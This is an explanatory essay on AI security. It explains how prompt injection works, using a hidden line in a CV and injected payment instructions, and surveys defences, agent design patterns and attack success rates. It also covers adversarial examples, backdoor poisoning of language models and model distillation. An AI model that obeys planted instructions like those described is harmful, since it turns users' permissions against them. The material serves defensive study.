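These controls were much narrower than passwords or antivirus software, which is one reason they disappeared and the others did not. WEP was a single design for Wi-Fi encryption, and nobody retired Wi-Fi encryption itself. "Antivirus" covers many products, and a manufacturer can replace every failing part of a product while keeping the name. The retired controls were also easy for users to give up. Replacing WEP or SHA-1 meant new equipment or a software update, and ending forced password changes only removed a chore. Bonneau and colleagues found no similarly convenient replacement for the password.

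### The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

When Tom's browser connects to the shop, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open network. Most systems do this with RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has standardised "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how organisations should move to them. NIST would disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

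That timetable lasted less than six weeks. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

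OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the findings only weaken some standards or break them completely.

Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are affected. When the NSA told organisations which algorithms to check for, it singled out elliptic curves other than two large ones, but not RSA. The curves it singled out include the 256-bit ones used across much of the internet. Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security specialist Schneier (2026) drew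 a similar conclusion in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and then heard from a source he considers reliable that one of them, P-256, was broken. The inference is plausible but not officially confirmed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

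Schneier also warns that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. SHA-1 was broken in this sense in 2005, but a practical attack came only in 2017. He thinks the new finding is almost certainly a weakness that nobody can yet exploit in practice.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published further AI results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.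 NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's research and remains confident in its standards. Schneier's first reaction was more cautious. The post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, so he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in them than in the old ones.

If the reports about P-256 are right, a control is failing while the requirement stays the same. The requirement may also last longer than the control. The NSA warns that adversaries already store encrypted messages to read once they can. Tom's address may still need protection in ten years, and switching algorithms next year will not protect a copy recorded today. The discovery also fits the continuity view's account of AI, since the companies say their models found flaws that already existed.

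### What the famous predictions can and cannot show

Twenty years of announcements that the password is dead don't show that the next one will be wrong. People remember these four predictions because they were bold, came from prominent speakers and seemed to fail. Researchers correctly warned in 2001 that WEP was unsafe, but hardly anyone lists their warning among famous predictions. The retired controls above are also a selective sample, chosen because their end was clear.

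Popular versions of these claims are also unreliable evidence. Headlines and hearsay exaggerated what Gates and the Jericho Forum said, whereas Gartner and Dye did use the words "obsolete" and "dead". To estimate fairly how often such claims come true, a researcher would record the exact wording of every claim made in a given year and follow them all, including the dull ones.

The case against WEP and SHA-1 rested on a specific attack that others could repeat and measure, and engineers had a replacement that did the same job. Gartner and Dye instead judged whether a whole category of product was worth its price, and such a judgement can be correct even if the control is still useful. Although the sample is small, it suggests checking whether a new claim rests on a repeatable attack and whether a replacement exists.

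## Whether prompt injection is a new class

Engineers could abandon WEP because a replacement did the same job, but specialists disagree about whether prompt injection will ever have a complete remedy. In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls prompt injection a new class of vulnerability and doubts that anyone will fully fix it. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query.

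### A CV with hidden text

David C's example is a recruitment tool that uses a language model to screen applicants. The developer writes an instruction and leaves a place for the CV:

```
Score whether this CV meets our requirements: [text of the CV]
```

This looks much like the web shop's SQL command before anyone parameterised it. One applicant adds a hidden line to her CV, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview. The attack then works as follows:

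1. The recruiter uploads the CV, and the software extracts all its text, including the hidden line.
2. The software joins the developer's instruction and the CV into a single prompt.
3. The model calculates likely next tokens from everything in the prompt. Its training has made it likely to produce text that complies with instructions, and the hidden line is an instruction.
4. The software records the approval as if it were an assessment of the CV.

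Specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection because the applicant has no direct access to the recruiter's system. The recruiter is the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

A language model has no equivalent of the database's boundary between commands and values. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Many products put special markers in the prompt to show where the developer's instructions end and other text begins, but those markers are tokens too. They change which continuation is likely, and no separate component enforces them.

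David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy. The recruitment tool has the authority to approve applicants, and the applicant gets it to use that authority for her. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises making attacks less likely and less harmful, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

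The next-token argument is slightly weaker than it seems, because generating text one token at a time doesn't rule out a model learning to treat instructions and documents differently. Current models have partly learned to do this, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, so a developer can only estimate how often a model will follow instructions contained in a CV.

### What the NCSC wrote in 2023

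The NCSC now warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. Its posts from August 2023, as they now stand, do not make that comparison, though some coverage suggests that the agency once did. In one of those posts, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C mentioned SQL injection as an example of a well-known problem that specialists know how to solve. He already suspected that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, an article published that month by the security company ThreatDown, attributed the comparison to the agency, but ThreatDown itself called prompt injection "not very different" from SQL injection.

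In the 2023 post's example, a bank gives its customers an AI assistant that can make payments. An attacker sends a customer a payment request with an instruction hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads her transactions, including the hidden instruction, and sends her money to the attacker. Unlike the applicant, this attacker needs the model to use a tool, which matters a great deal for the defences.

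### The telephone parallel

In the 1960s, AT&T's telephone network carried its control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. The hacker John Draper discovered that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right note, and other people imitated the tones that signalled a dropped coin. AT&T could not stop this whole class of trick by changing the tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret. In the 1980s, the Signaling System 7 standard solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

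Schneier, like David C, sees the same mixing of data with commands in SQL injection and buffer overflows. *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), a post on the software blog text/plain, argues similarly under the heading "Nothing New Under the Sun". It traces buffer overflows to a basic design choice in ordinary computers and describes an AI agent misled by a web page as a confused deputy.

The telephone network is a better argument than SQL injection for treating prompt injection as an old class of flaw. Attackers could whistle control tones into the phone for years before anyone installed a remedy, and the remedy didn't change which class of attack this was. So the lack of a remedy for prompt injection today doesn't by itself make the flaw new.

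But Schneier does not think developers can copy the telephone engineers' solution. The telephone network could connect a call without interpreting the conversation. A language model has to respond to the text it receives, because a summary of Tom's complaint must depend on what Tom wrote. Schneier calls the text's influence on the output "a feature, not a bug". He expects that a researcher will someday separate data from commands in AI models, though a 2025 issue of his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, included an item titled "We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs".

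The recommended precautions are also familiar. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, another NCSC post from 2023, Martin R suggested putting a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions, along with access controls and regular updates. David C recommends enforcing limits with ordinary software and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* calls this least privilege.

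The rule works well for the bank. A stranger who sends a payment request has no right to move the customer's money, so an assistant that has read the request should lose access to the payment tool. The rule works badly for the recruiter because the applicant has no right to approve anyone, so a model that has read the applicant's CV could not approve anyone either, and the tool would have no purpose. The recruiter could treat the model's score as advice and make the decision herself, but the hidden line would still distort that advice.

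### Marking, training and filtering

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. Microsoft (2025), which calls indirect prompt injection "a new class of adversarial techniques", does this with a method named Spotlighting. In a basic version, the software puts tags around the CV, and the developer's instruction tells the model to assess whatever is between the tags and never obey it. This adds little to the prompt and removes no features. But the model processes the tags and the CV together, and nothing forces it to give the tags more weight. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that developers generally designed and tested such defences against fixed sets of handwritten attacks. Microsoft uses Spotlighting alongside other layers, including detection tools.

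Another approach is to train the model to rank instructions, with the developer's first, the user's second, and text from documents or tools last. Trainers create many examples in which a document contradicts the user, and adjust the model until it usually follows the user. Google's team could also train each new version of Gemini on attacks that had worked against the previous one. Shi and colleagues warn that handwritten attacks cover too few cases, so a model trained on them may still fail against an unfamiliar attack in the same scenario. They used a wider range of attacks and scenarios, which made the protection more general.

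Some researchers think no amount of training will fully solve the problem, according to Slashdot's July 2026 summary, *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. Their reason is that roles, the labels that distinguish a user's text from a developer's or a tool's, are fundamental to how language models work. One researcher, Cui, advises organisations to expect that anything an agent does could be unsafe.

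Filters work outside the model. An input filter looks for planted instructions, often using a second language model, which an attacker can also try to fool. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Output filters work better when a program can recognise the harm. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks on models that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code has no comparable way to check whether a CV deserved the score a model gave it.

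Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve defences failed against them, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study in which eight failed.

### Designs that restrict what an agent can do

Other researchers accept that planted text will sometimes fool the model and try to limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose one guiding principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

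| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | The agent cannot use a result to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it receives any untrusted text | Planted text can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself wrongly classified |
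| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The second model can still return a wrong answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted text | Planted text can change the content of a planned email |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request still influences the first step, such as a database search |

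The code-then-execute design comes from CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe:

1. A model receives only her request. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to John's address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the calendar, which may include an entry that an outsider planted.
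3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries.
4. The software sends the result to John.

The planted entry can't add a recipient or start another tool, because the program was complete before either model received the entry. This protection comes from the structure of the system, so it holds even if the attacker fools the second model every time. But the entry can still change the content of the email to John. The dual-model design separates the two models in a similar way. If the second model finds an email address in a document, the software stores it under a label, and the first model can instruct the software to send a message to that label without receiving the address.

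These designs make the agent less useful. For example, an assistant asked to do whatever a supplier's email requests cannot plan its actions before reading the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents with narrower jobs. In their ten case studies, three of the designs suit an email and calendar assistant, but only the dual model suits a software engineering agent. Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action preserves more flexibility, but it slows the work, and tired users approve actions they shouldn't.

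Planning first would protect the bank's customer from an injected payment, because a plan to read her transactions and compare two months contains no payment. The hidden instruction could only falsify the answer. For screening CVs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce or the dual model. Map-reduce gives each CV its own model, so an applicant cannot lower a rival's score or have other people's details emailed to her. She can still raise her own score, which was all David C's applicant wanted.

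### How well current models resist

By the autumn of 2026, prompt injection looked almost solved on some tests. Attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition, where people try to hijack AI agents, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

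Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a harder test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task and the last tool's reply contains planted text. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood pressure readings. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right values. The attacker was an AI system built on Gemini 4 Argon, and it had up to 320 tries per scenario.

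| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted 150 tries | Scenarios in which it resisted every try |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three models have open weights and score well on ordinary tests of ability. A company that picks a model for its general performance could therefore choose one that barely resists a persistent attacker.

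The attacking model's strength also mattered. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of the three Flash models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario. When they used Argon itself as the attacker, it did so in 87 percent of scenarios. An unchanged model that passes this year's test may therefore do worse against next year's attackers.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the models with Gemini's external defences switched off, so a finished product should do better. They also chose harmless goals, such as the blood pressure entry, to measure a model's ability to ignore planted instructions separately from its knowledge of what looks dangerous. A model might have been more likely to reject a request to steal passwords. They argue, however, that an attacker can combine innocent steps to produce a harmful result. Ransomware, for example, can be built from listing files,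 encrypting them and deleting the originals, each of which is routine on its own.

Results also vary with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 found that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed. Some cases therefore seem to resist repeated attempts, while others fail after only a few.

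### Attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, the example in OWASP's list for AI agents, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection* explains that the victim did not have to click on anything. An attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about the inbox, Copilot added the email to its prompt and followed the instructions. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025.

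Other attempts are closer to marketing than to theft. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, placed behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Like David C's applicant, these companies wanted a better recommendation. Free tools have made the technique very easy to use, and Microsoft has added protections to Copilot.

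In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The same month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

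These cases establish that the flaw exists in real products and that outsiders try to exploit it. They are weaker evidence of how much harm it does, because finding planted text on a website doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

### Microsoft's forecast

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team use an argument about cost to compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a flaw now largely contained but not eliminated. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. They conclude that training can make attacks harder but never impossible. Since no system is completely secure, they argue, the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it earns. Developers can raise the cost by repeatedly attacking their own product and fixing what they find, and governments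 can raise it further with security rules and penalties.

David C also expects developers to reduce the risk without removing it, but he is more worried about the period before they do. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had adequate protection. Better defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software.

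Both comparisons are with flaws that had a remedy that works however skilled the attacker is. A trained model's resistance, however, depends on who is attacking, as the fall from 100 to 87 percent showed. Defenders who rely on training will therefore have to keep improving their models to keep up with better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues also advise against relying on stronger models alone.

The forecast is more plausible for agents with restrictive designs, whose protection does not depend on the model. If banks adopt these designs, hidden instructions in payment references could become about as manageable as buffer overflows. The comparison gives a recruiter much less reason for optimism. Bullwinkel and colleagues set no date or measure of success for their forecast, so nobody will be able to say exactly when it has failed.

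### The four tests

Prompt injection looks new by the test of detection, though this is the weakest of the four tests of novelty. A scanner can look for SQL queries that a developer built from typed text, but every prompt that includes an outside document has the same weakness, so no particular line of code stands out. Testers have to try attacks instead, and the results from Gray Swan and Google DeepMind show that what they find depends heavily on which attacks they try. David C suggested in 2023 that such tests might need to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people.

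Prompt injection also breaks the assumption, normally built into access controls, that a program using Tom's account is doing what its developer wrote or what Tom asked. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email still has Tom's permissions, so it passes every check that Tom would. The assumption was never entirely safe, as Hardy's compiler showed, but almost any text an agent reads can lead it to break the assumption.

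In its cause, prompt injection is closer to attacks on the old telephone network than to SQL injection, because the network, like a language model, had no boundary between data and commands. Engineers could add one to the network without losing anything callers wanted, but nobody has managed the equivalent with a language model.

The known remedy for SQL injection, parameterised queries, has no equivalent for prompt injection, so prompt injection is a new class by that comparison. The comparison with the confused deputy is harder. If the attacker wants the agent to make a payment, the problem is an old one, and the old remedy of tying each action to the authority of the person who requested it works well, provided that software outside the model enforces it. If the attacker only wants a higher score or a kinder summary, the flaw meets the standard for a new class, because the model needs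 only the permissions it must have to do its job and none can be withheld.

Prompt injection has a precedent outside software. Help-desk employees sometimes reset a password for a convincing impostor, and companies have no complete remedy for that either. They train their staff and limit what one employee can approve alone.

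## Attacks on trained models and their older counterparts

Prompt injection works on models that follow instructions. Much of the AI in industry does a simpler job, such as labelling an email as spam or an order as fraudulent. Such a model has no instructions to override, but an attacker can still give it misleading input, corrupt its training data, copy it, or use its answers to learn about the people in that data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, classifies them by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. It omits break-ins to the servers that host a model, which older taxonomies cover.

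### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a trained model gets it wrong. Formally, let f be a model that gives an image x its correct label y, and let ε be the most that any pixel may change. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if:

- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and
- f(x′) ≠ y, although y is still the correct label.

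An attacker who wants a specific wrong label t needs f(x′) = t, which is harder. Some definitions limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

A linear model shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose the web shop scans handwritten order numbers, and a model has to tell 7s from 3s in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adds the results:

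```
score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + w784·x784
```

A positive score means 7 and a negative score means 3. To make a 3 pass as a 7, the attacker raises a pixel by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative, so every change pushes the score up. If the weights average 0.1 in size, and no pixel is already at its limit, the score rises by this much:

```
0.01 × 0.1 × 784 = 0.784
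```

An image that scored −0.5 now scores 0.284, and the model labels it a 7. A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, so a person would be unlikely to notice it.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.1, they typically move the score by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.028, which is 28 times less than an attacker's changes would. A model can therefore handle dusty scans well and still fail against an attacker.

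Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a simple model that confused 3s and 7s only 1.6 percent of the time. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the model's error, it got 99 percent wrong. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can calculate its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker then shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used this one-step method to make a network misclassify 89.4 percent of altered images of digits.

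Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the linear explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention that models may instead rely on patterns that help predict the label but do not match human perception.

### Why nobody can patch the flaw

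The digit model, like a language model, has no faulty line of code to correct. It also has no single faulty weight, because each weight contributes about 0.001 of the 0.784 and changing one would barely affect the attack. The attack uses the same weights that let the model tell a 3 from a 7, so the developer's main option is to train a different model.

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data with their correct labels. It cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, while training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2 percent or more. Vassilev and colleagues consider two other defences promising. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which often allows a proof that no small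 enough change to the input could alter that answer. Formal verification is used to look for such a proof for the network itself, but it is too slow for large networks.

Many other defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the drawbacks of the surviving defences by comparing 186 hardened image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models on standard sets of labelled images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

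| Picture collection | Hardened models | Their average accuracy on normal images | Their average accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

Comparing hardened models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy hardening loses, because the ordinary model often has a better design too. Where Bunzel could compare models of the same design, hardening lowered accuracy on normal images by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 percent of normal images correctly but only 75.3 percent under attack.

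These results also apply only if the attacker keeps to the stated limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst case across those attacks.

### Spam filters and intrusion detection

People were evading automated detectors long before neural networks became common. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies from 2004 that constructed adversarial examples for linear spam filters. Malware authors similarly disguised files so that antivirus signatures no longer matched.

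Some ways of evading intrusion detection have an exact remedy. An attacker can split a request into overlapping packets that the detector reassembles differently from the target server. The detector then inspects harmless text while the server receives the attack. The server's behaviour is the standard for correct reassembly, so an engineer can fix this by making the detector reassemble packets the same way.

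An image model has no such standard. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels make a 7, which is why developers train models for the task. A developer can add each successful adversarial example to the training data, much as an antivirus company adds signatures, but the attacker can then calculate new examples against the retrained model.

### What attackers have done so far

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argued that research had drifted away from practice. One of its case studies examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector used several models to judge a page's appearance and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers used simple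 methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and none appeared to have calculated their changes.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but the sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. The 4,600 pages would not include any that a carefully calculated attack had caused the detector to classify confidently as safe. Cropping and blurring can also change many pixels by a large amount, so those pages may not meet the formal definition of an adversarial example. They have more in common with the malware author's disguises.

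Other cases follow the same pattern. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also list security products that researchers evaded with more technical methods, but those demonstrations did not lead to criminal attacks.

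*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE. In some, the attack would not have given a realistic attacker anything they wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks on network intrusion detection as impractical, because outsiders have neither a copy of the model nor a way to query it. It also states that no real attacker is known to have used gradients for this purpose, but the paper comes from Apruzzese's group, so this is not independent confirmation.

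However, an attacker can exploit the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, checks the detector's response and keeps the changes that help most. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This makes a public service with an unlimited free trial much easier to attack than a detector inside a company's network.

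### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. Some attackers want to make the whole model useless, some want a wrong answer for a few chosen inputs, and some want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger.

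Suppose the web shop trains a fraud detector on its past orders. A criminal places 200 small orders with the same odd delivery note and pays for all of them. The shop correctly labels these orders honest, so the trained model may treat the note as a sign of honesty. The criminal then adds the note to a large order placed with a stolen card. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the examples but none of the labels.

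A language model's training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, so larger training sets seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

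They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which they made in three steps:

1. They took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document.
2. They added a trigger phrase.
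3. They added between 400 and 900 randomly chosen tokens, which read as gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training text. A 0.1 percent share would have been 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

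Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The study does not demonstrate a complete attack on a real product. In the models trained from scratch, Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors that produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of limited use to a criminal. They did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest model they tested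 was far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers also inserted the documents directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The result is still strong evidence against relying on the volume of clean text for protection.

The older counterpart of poisoning training data is tampering with the supply chain, for example by hiding a back door in a software component that other companies install. The same precautions apply. A developer can record where data came from, restrict who may change it and check that nobody has altered it since. But that check proves only that a web page is unchanged since the developer collected it, not that its author was honest. A shop can vet a data set of a few thousand of its own orders, but a set of 260 billion tokens is too large for anyone to read.

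Trained models differ from ordinary software more in repair than in prevention. Once someone finds a backdoor in ordinary code, a programmer can delete it, but a model's backdoor is spread over many parameters, and retraining without the poisoned documents requires finding those documents. Vassilev and colleagues describe tools that reconstruct a trigger or look for unusual training examples, but most were designed for image models with a fixed visual trigger. They also cite a result that defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack.

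Most known real-world cases involve systems that kept learning from strangers. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails.

### Copying a model through its answers

The digit model from earlier is easy to copy if it returns its exact score. An attacker submits an image that is black (0) except for one white pixel (1), and the score is that pixel's weight. By doing this for each of the 784 pixels, the attacker can copy the whole model without breaking into any system.

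Large networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that, in general, even a copy with equivalent behaviour would take too much computation to obtain. But an approximate copy may be enough for a rival. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

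In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It said that the companies spread their requests over cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. Neither source is neutral, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and the US government has its own interest in the contest with China.

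The older counterpart is reverse engineering, in which a company buys a rival's product and studies it to learn how it works. Software companies could make that harder by keeping the program on their own servers and showing customers only the results. This protects a model less well, because competitors can use the results as training data. Training on enough of a model's answers can replace much of the work of building a competing one, whereas a competitor who watches a web shop's checkout still has to write the code for its own.

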